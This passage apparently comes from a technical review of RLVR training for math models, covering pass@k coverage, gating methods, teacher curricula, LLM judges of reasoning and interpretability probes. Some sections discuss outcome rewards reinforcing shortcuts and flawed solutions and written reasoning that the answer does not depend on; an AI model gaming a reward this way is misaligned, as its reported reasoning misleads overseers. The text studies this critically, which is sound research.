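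Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH training set for 20 passes. By the end, 64% of the training weight was on problems the model answered correctly seven or eight times out of eight, up from 16% at the start. Accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off at about 72% after five passes. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench barely changed, rising from 37.3 to 37.7, while average pass@256, which measures coverage, fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

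Chen and colleagues also counted problem by problem, on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. Some changes between two such tests are luck, so they calculated how many correct answers it takes to be reasonably sure that a change is real. If a problem's success rate has not changed and the two tests together produce one correct answer, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the second test. If they produce five, the chance that all five fall in the second test is about 3%.

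| Change after 20 passes | Problems | With at least 5 correct answers in the test where the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved, then solved | 38 of 265 | 3 |
| Solved, then unsolved | 152 of 711 | 32 |

The team presents the 38 problems as evidence that RLVR makes new problems solvable, but these gains are much less well established than the losses. Only three of the 38 pass the 5% test, and with hundreds of problems tested, one or two of those three could also be luck. Earlier in training, after the second pass, 70 problems had become solvable, but again only three had five or more correct answers.

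A second experiment is more favourable to RLVR. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups because it subtracts the group's average reward, so they used an algorithm that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without that subtraction. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks they report. Updating only on groups with more correct answers could lower pass@256, and the drop was larger at higher success rates.

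Those updates contained no correct answers, so the model can't have learned a new solution from one. More likely, making the usual wrong answers less probable made unusual answers more probable. The model could already solve some of these problems occasionally. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer, but 256 attempts will almost certainly include one.

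The proposed method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), puts about two thirds of the training weight on groups with no correct answer and most of the rest on groups with one. It ignores groups with four or more. The table compares pass@256 for BBG and ordinary REINFORCE.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
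| Minerva Math | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG also raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points over the base model, so a model can become more accurate without losing coverage. The results are weaker evidence that coverage can grow, because it hardly changed on three benchmarks and the gain on AIME 2025 was three problems in a single training run. The scoring was also generous, since a response counted as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the answer.

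Stopping early is a simpler remedy. With a related algorithm, training for five passes instead of twenty gave a higher pass@256 on Minerva Math (79.4 vs. 77.9) but a lower pass@1 (36.0 vs. 38.9). The longer run is therefore better for someone who takes only one answer per problem.

### Problems the base model rarely solves

Training is most likely to make a model lose its ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how this could happen even when no wrong answer is rewarded. Most groups of answers to such a problem contain no correct one, so GRPO gets no signal from them. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied, and the rare solution may become too unlikely to be sampled at all.

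The proposed remedy applies ordinary GRPO only to problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and uses the other problems only to keep the model close to its original behaviour. BBG does nearly the reverse and concentrates on that second group. Both methods try to protect rare solutions, the proposed remedy by leaving them alone and BBG by penalizing the common wrong answers to the same problems.

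Zhou's measurements don't show which of them is correct. The paper reports an average of 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solves, but only 201 lost problems overall. Its scores for the base model and one of its trained models also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, which would be very unlikely for separate random samples. The argument is plausible without the numbers, and the losses counted by Chen and colleagues partly support it. Of the 152 problems their model lost, 120 had fewer than five correct answers in 256 attempts before training.

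*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) changes how the weights are updated. At regular intervals, the method moves the weights a small distance in the direction that makes the objective worse, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly with little damage to the objective. Kim and colleagues report higher pass@256 with no loss of single-attempt accuracy when they combine the method with GRPO, DAPO and a third algorithm. They also offer a proof that it slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct solutions. But the proof assumes that the correction outweighs the leftover terms, which restates the conclusion, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

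### A curriculum with help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to extend coverage directly, and their five models include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They repeated a cycle three times:

- The model attempts each training problem 256 times, which sorts the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer takes.
- A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and the model trains on them.
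- GRPO then trains the model on a chosen range of difficulty, which changes from cycle to cycle as the model improves.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five models had failed all 256 attempts on a total of 538 test problems. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these, 90 of them by Llama, but no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before.

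| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pass@256 | Before | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| MATH-500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |

Ordinary RLVR reduced Llama's coverage on MATH-500 by 18 points, one of the largest losses in this literature. RRV and colleagues had found a much smaller loss for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The curriculum's gains are harder to interpret because the method combines RLVR with learning from a teacher's solutions, which Yue and colleagues would expect to extend coverage. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the starting model and with ordinary RLVR. A run with the teacher's solutions but no curriculum, or with the curriculum but no teacher's solutions, would show which one produced the gains. The teacher supplied only about twenty solutions per cycle, so if these caused the gains, the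 model needed very little teaching.

The baselines are also suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.2 on a single attempt at MATH-500, where other teams have measured 36.8 and 43.6. A Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.2, which is hardly believable for a reasoning model. Something in the test, perhaps the length limit or the answer format, must have caused many otherwise correct attempts to fail. So the models could probably already solve some of the 538 "unsolved" problems, and the curriculum may have taught them to finish their answers properly. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The main one gives Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9 on MATH-500 after the curriculum, while a more detailed one lists 63.9 as pass@2 and 46.1 as pass@1.

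### Granite's hardest training problems

Runwal and colleagues report another case of newly solved problems, from the reinforcement learning stage of PRISM. They tracked their mid-trained Granite-3.3-8B on its hardest training problems. The model's success rate rose steadily on programming problems it had failed in all 16 attempts, and also rose on the hardest math problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the model can solve.

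The math result doesn't bear on that claim, because the model had already solved each of these problems exactly once in its 16 attempts. The programming problems are better evidence, since a program that passes a set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. But 16 failures don't show that the model couldn't solve a problem, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time still fails 16 times in a row in 19% of cases. The problems were also in the training set, so the model could improve on them by practising them. The same measurement on held-out problems, with a few hundred attempts each before training, would be much more informative.

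### Guesses and rare successes

Guessing becomes a serious problem when models get many attempts, especially on the AIME, which has only 1,000 possible answers. Random picks would include the right answer 23% of the time with 256 attempts and 64% of the time with 1,024. Models don't guess at random, but a base model whose answers vary widely makes more distinct guesses than a trained model that keeps repeating itself. Guessing therefore tends to favour the base model at the values of k where it takes the lead.

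Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally got right when asked to answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. So the base model's rare successes often rest on sound reasoning, although a dozen AIME problems are too few to show how often. Scoring that checks the reasoning as well as the answer can test this on a larger scale.

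The opposite error is to treat a problem as impossible because every attempt failed. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 17% after 16 failures, 1.2% after 256, and 0.3% after 1,024. Chance also affects whether a problem with a very low success rate is counted as solvable. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 54% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, so two tests of an unchanged model would give different results about half the time.

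The sampling settings also limit which solutions can appear. Yue and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that group cannot appear, however many attempts the model makes. If training raises the token's probability enough to bring it into the group, the problem becomes solvable in the test, even though the model gave the solution some chance before training.

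### How much a rise in probability is worth

New abilities and abilities the base model already had are less distinct than the argument suggests. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 50%. The average number of attempts needed falls from 1,000 to 2. By the strict standard, the model has learned nothing new, because the base model would have solved the problem eventually. But people would not usually say that a student can prove a theorem if the student succeeds once in a thousand tries. A user also could not find the one correct response among 999 wrong ones by taking the most common answer.

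Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to measure the limits of a model's reasoning rather than its usefulness, and it is a good choice for that purpose. If RLVR can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces, then the base model limits which problems training can make solvable, and more training of the same kind will not raise that limit. The base model's rare solutions are also usable where a verifier is available, as in much of math and programming. A person with enough computing power can sample thousands of answers and keep the ones that pass, and a trained model that has lost some of those solutions is less useful for this.

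The range of problems a model can solve can grow during training. A model trained with GRPO will almost never learn from a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts. But if practice on related problems raises the rate to 1%, the model can start to learn from that problem. Repeating this process could let a model solve problems well beyond those the base model would solve with a realistic amount of sampling. Zero RL on about 8,000 GSM8K and MATH problems offers little opportunity for this, since many of those problems are easy and Qwen2.5-7B can already solve 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts.

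A convincing demonstration would need new problems that the base model fails thousands of times and the trained model solves regularly. The training would have to use no solutions from a teacher, and the result would have to hold across several training runs. The three problems in the overtraining study come closest. They were solved at least five times in 256 attempts, after at least 256 failures.

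## Examining the solutions and the model's internals

Every count of solved problems so far has relied on the final answer, but a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. In one AIME 2024 problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B counted 20 working colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model's final answer, 371, was still correct.

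The example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A verifier would give this solution full reward.

### How a flawed solution gets reinforced

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows how rewarding correct answers given without reasoning can harm a model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single hard geometry problem, which the model sometimes answered correctly by writing only a boxed 40. Over 58 training steps, its average response to test problems shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0 to 48.4. The damage is normally much smaller because ordinary training uses thousands of problems, few of which are so easy to guess.

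Wen and colleagues offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average. Let p be the share of sound solutions to a problem, α the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for a flawed one. In a large group of answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  flawed: −p(α − β)/σ

The average advantage is positive for sound solutions and negative for flawed ones whenever α, the share of sound solutions that end in the right answer, is greater than β, the same share for flawed solutions. Suppose that 20% of solutions are sound, α is 90% and β is 10%. Sound solutions then get an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. But 31% of the right answers come from flawed solutions, and each of those solutions gets +1.69, the same as a sound solution with the right answer.

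The proof treats all flawed solutions as one group, which obscures the most worrying case, a shortcut that always gives the right answer to a problem. GRPO will reinforce such a shortcut as strongly as a valid method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way. The proof also covers only the training problems, so it can't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

*FAPO* (2025) reports that, across various models, 20% to 40% of responses with correct answers have flawed solutions. Such solutions were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved. The researchers take this pattern to show how flaws disappear during training, though they inferred this from success rates rather than by tracking a training run.

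The reward can also penalize useful reasoning. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), two 30B reasoning models restarted from the first 90% of their own reasoning. Some restarts from a correct attempt ended in a wrong answer, especially when the original was short, and many restarts from an incorrect attempt ended in a right one. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in those incorrect attempts, including the useful ones.

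### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues propose a stricter version of pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, in which an attempt succeeds only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If two of four attempts have the right answer but only one of those two also has correct reasoning, ordinary pass@2 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5.

Hundreds of thousands of solutions were too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a language model to judge the reasoning. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on solutions from a much larger DeepSeek model. They instructed it to go through each solution step by step, list any missing steps and any errors of calculation, logic or concept, and finish with a yes or no. It judged every solution three times, and the researchers report results under three rules, which require one, two or all three verdicts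 to be yes.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by the DAPO team. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, as in the results behind the earlier dispute over whether RLVR makes new problems solvable. When both the answer and the reasoning had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which is newer than the base model.

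Results differed on the older and easier tests. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, so training had little left to improve, and leaked problems may have helped the base model. On Minerva Math, the trained model had no advantage. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because many Minerva problems are physics questions with free-form answers, while the model's DAPO training used math problems with whole-number answers.

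They also repeated the DAPO training, reaching about 44% on AIME 2024 compared with the original 50%, and judged solutions produced along the way. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model solved most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flaws.

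### Can the judge be trusted?

Judging each solution three times reduces random mistakes. If the judge wrongly approves a flawed solution 10% of the time, and its three verdicts are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if the judge can't detect that a step is invalid, it will probably approve that step all three times.

The judge also counts missing steps as errors, which could put the base model at a disadvantage. A correct but terse solution may fail where a longer one using the same idea passes. Some of the gap on the AIME could therefore come from RLVR teaching the model to explain its solutions more fully, which makes them easier to check, rather than to find better solutions.

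Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand. They present cases in which the base model reached the right answer through bad reasoning and the judge correctly rejected the solution. In one, the model had to find a distance inside a tetrahedron. It used a wrong formula for the volume, filled in a matrix incorrectly, and then wrote the right answer, 104, without calculating it. The judge noticed the incorrect entries but gave the wrong position for at least one of them. The model may have remembered 104 from its training data or guessed it, which is quite possible over a thousand attempts.

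These cases support the claim that the base model gets undeserved credit. They provide much less evidence about how often the judge approves flawed solutions by the trained model, which would inflate the gap. Yue and colleagues read a few of the rare successes of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B by hand and found that most rested on sound reasoning, so a base model's rare successes aren't all luck.

### When the model doesn't need its written reasoning

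Even a sound solution may have little to do with how the model got its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this on ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning tasks. The researchers measured how much the answer depended on the written reasoning and whether a separate verifier could recover the answer from it. RLVR did not generally improve either measure, except on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The models could solve many of the tasks without writing any reasoning, so training could raise their accuracy without improving the reasoning they wrote.

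Competition math probably depends more on written work than many of these tasks do, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a higher score means better explanations.

A drop in errors can also mislead, because a model may make fewer errors by writing out less of its reasoning. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used a language model as a judge to look for errors in 80 solutions to problems about cause and effect. For a 7B model, RLVR reduced the share of solutions with errors from 85% to 47.5% and raised the share of error-free derivations from 13.8% to 52.5%. For a 3B model, the share with errors also fell, from 95% to 61.3%, but the model produced no error-free derivations before or after RLVR. It had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, and the judge found none in 96% of its responses.

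### Counting checks, cases and subgoals

Another approach is to count particular kinds of reasoning. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label instances of checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and listing cases on OlympiadBench.

| Base model | Change during zero RL |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Checking and listing cases became about three to four times as common |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Similar rise; checking and backtracking went from almost none to about half of responses |
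| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Setting subgoals became four to five times as common, with some growth in checking and listing cases |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Little change from an already high level |
| Mistral-7B | Low throughout |

Some of the new behaviour was clearly useful. In one example, the trained Mistral-Small-24B checked its solution by substituting it back into the original expression, which the base model did not do. The solution failed, so the trained model tried another possibility and got the right answer.

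The totals are harder to interpret because accuracy did not track them in either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. A label records only that a check is present, and a model can "check" a calculation by repeating the same mistake. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment on the number game is stronger evidence that these habits matter, because they added the habits before training and then measured the effect. Counting words such as "wait" or "verify" is a poor substitute for labelling, since Zeng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between such keywords and the behaviours.

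Response length is even weaker evidence of better reasoning. Of the ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not come to write notably longer responses, yet it had the largest average gain, 22.3 points over six benchmarks. A poor prompt for the base model probably inflated that gain. Responses can also get longer without better reasoning, either because the model produces gibberish, as Mistral-7B did, or because GRPO divides by response length.

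Reinforcement learning can improve accuracy while shortening answers. Runwal and colleagues tested models on 200 MATH-500 problems and found that the mid-trained Granite-3.3-8B gained 4 points during reinforcement learning as its median response fell from 2,254 tokens to 1,700. Nemotron-H gained 21 points with slightly shorter responses. Both models had learned to write long solutions during mid-training, so reinforcement learning may simply have removed unnecessary material.

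### How much the weights change

Reinforcement learning and mid-training also differ greatly in how much they change a model's weights. Runwal and colleagues calculated the share of Granite-3.3-8B's weights that changed by more than a given percentage of their original value.

| Change greater than | Mid-training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.9% | 17.7% |
| 1% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
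| 10% | 79.9% | 0.5% |

At the 1% threshold, reinforcement learning changed about 5% of the weights, while mid-training changed nearly all of them. The contrast was similar in Nemotron-H. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model learns new abilities in mid-training and that reinforcement learning only refines them.

But the training settings explain much of the difference. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 100 times higher in mid-training, and mid-training ran for 25 times as many steps. With the optimizer that Runwal and colleagues used, a single step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. In reinforcement learning, the rate started at 0.0000005 and fell steadily over 1,000 steps, so a weight could move by roughly 0.00025 if every step pushed it the same way. That is 1% of a weight of 0.025, so larger weights could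 hardly have reached the 1% threshold. A fairer comparison would use similar learning rates and numbers of steps.

The size of the change is also a poor guide to its effect. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed about as many weights, by about as much, in base models that had not been through mid-training as in models that had, but the base models improved far less. The team describes the two sets of changes as identical, but it compared their size and location, not their direction. Direction can matter a great deal. Two versions of mid-training, with and without science data, moved Granite's weights almost exactly the same distance but in quite different directions (the cosine similarity was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). Only the version with science data led to a large gain on science questions.

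### Comparing internal representations

The same team compared the models' internal activity using centered kernel alignment, or CKA. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Runwal and colleagues gave the same 200 texts to two versions of a model and averaged the hidden states over each text, which gave one list per text. If the lists from the two versions form the rows of the matrices X and Y,

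CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, the formula makes a table for each version of how similar every text is to every other, and then measures how well the two tables agree. A CKA of 1 means that both versions group the texts in the same way.

CKA between the mid-trained models and the same models after reinforcement learning was above 0.998 at every layer. This held for Granite, Llama and Nemotron-H, on encyclopedia articles, web pages and GSM8K questions. Mid-training had much larger effects, which varied by model. On GSM8K questions, CKA between the base and mid-trained versions fell to about 0.63 in Granite's last layer and 0.41 in one of Nemotron-H's later layers.

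Reinforcement learning evidently didn't reorganize how these models represent text in general. CKA doesn't settle whether it changed how they reason, because CKA averages over all the tokens in a text that someone else wrote. The choice between a good step and a bad one may depend on a small difference at a single token in the model's own solution. Llama gained 21.5 points on the 200 MATH-500 problems during reinforcement learning, yet its CKA stayed at 0.9996 or higher.

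### New features and unchanged error signals

Two studies from 2026 looked for more specific changes and appear to disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) reports that new internal features emerged during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, November 2026) reports that a model's internal signals of arithmetic errors stayed the same.

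The May study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable pattern in the text. The researchers trained the autoencoder on layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at the end of reinforcement learning, then applied it to 29 checkpoints from the same run. They gave each feature a score, which was higher if the feature was more active on words associated with reasoning than on other words. Of the 24,576 features, 13 had scores near zero at the start and clearly positive scores at the end.

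The researchers argue that RLVR built these features from scratch. But one of the four they describe responds to "The final answer is" and another to "we can write", so these two could reflect a change in wording. An autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint also tends to find features that suit that checkpoint, and some may look weak in earlier checkpoints only because the model then represented the same thing slightly differently.

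The number of new features did not predict how much training improved benchmark scores. Training on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features that the other training sets did not, compared with 4 for medium problems and 5 for easy ones. But training on those hard problems raised the average score over five benchmarks only from the base model's 30.9 to 31.9, while training on medium problems raised it to 38.1.

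The study also used the features to guide training, giving extra weight to some tokens and ranking the answers in groups that were all correct or all wrong. The average was 38.4, compared with 36.7 or 37.6 for ordinary training (the paper gives both figures). Solving two more AIME problems accounts for most of the larger gain, so this is weak evidence that the features help the model reason.

Bangera and Gupta followed 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600 of RLVR, on GSM8K. They took problems the model had solved and planted an error in an early step, such as adding 3 to one of the numbers, changing an operation or scaling a result. The model then continued the solution. They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden states whether the solution contained a planted error.

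They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen solution with an error above one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range no larger than the measurement's uncertainty. Scores for the other two errors were similarly flat. They used a second probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 during the reasoning steps, so the method could detect a change from training where there was one.

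However, there was little improvement to explain. Pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is three more problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta's first checkpoint was already 200 steps into RLVR, so the high pass@256 doesn't prove their claim that the model had the knowledge beforehand. In a follow-up with more examples, the probe also reached 0.98 at layer 6, which leaves almost no room for the signal to become clearer.

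The autoencoder tracks which patterns are active as a model works through a problem, while the probe tests whether one kind of error is detectable at a given point. A model can change how it sets out a solution without changing how it represents a wrong sum. Bangera and Gupta found the clearest change at the final answer, and one of the new features responds to the phrase that introduces that answer. This match could be a coincidence, because the models, the training problems and the size of the gains were all different.

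### What would count as better reasoning

For written solutions, the best evidence would be a higher share of sound solutions on a new exam, graded by mathematicians who don't know which model wrote them. The graders would have to accept short but valid arguments and give no credit for length. The comparison should also include a base model with a good prompt, because a change of style alone can raise scores, as it did when Qwen2.5-Math wrote more of its solutions as code.

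More checking would count as better reasoning if it caught more errors. Bangera and Gupta's procedure could test this, because it separates continuations in which the model repairs the planted error from those in which the error leads to a wrong answer. If a model repaired more of the same errors after RLVR than before, its reasoning would have improved even if the probe's score stayed the same, since the model could be making better use of a signal it already had.

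To show that a change in the weights or hidden states improved problem solving, researchers would need to undo the change and find that the model got worse at solving new problems, while its formatting and its ability to finish an answer stayed the same. The size of the change alone would not be enough. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they restored a few layers of Qwen to look for memorized answers. The equivalent test for the new features is to switch off the one that responds to "we can write" and see whether the model can no longer set up an equation or just introduces it with different words.
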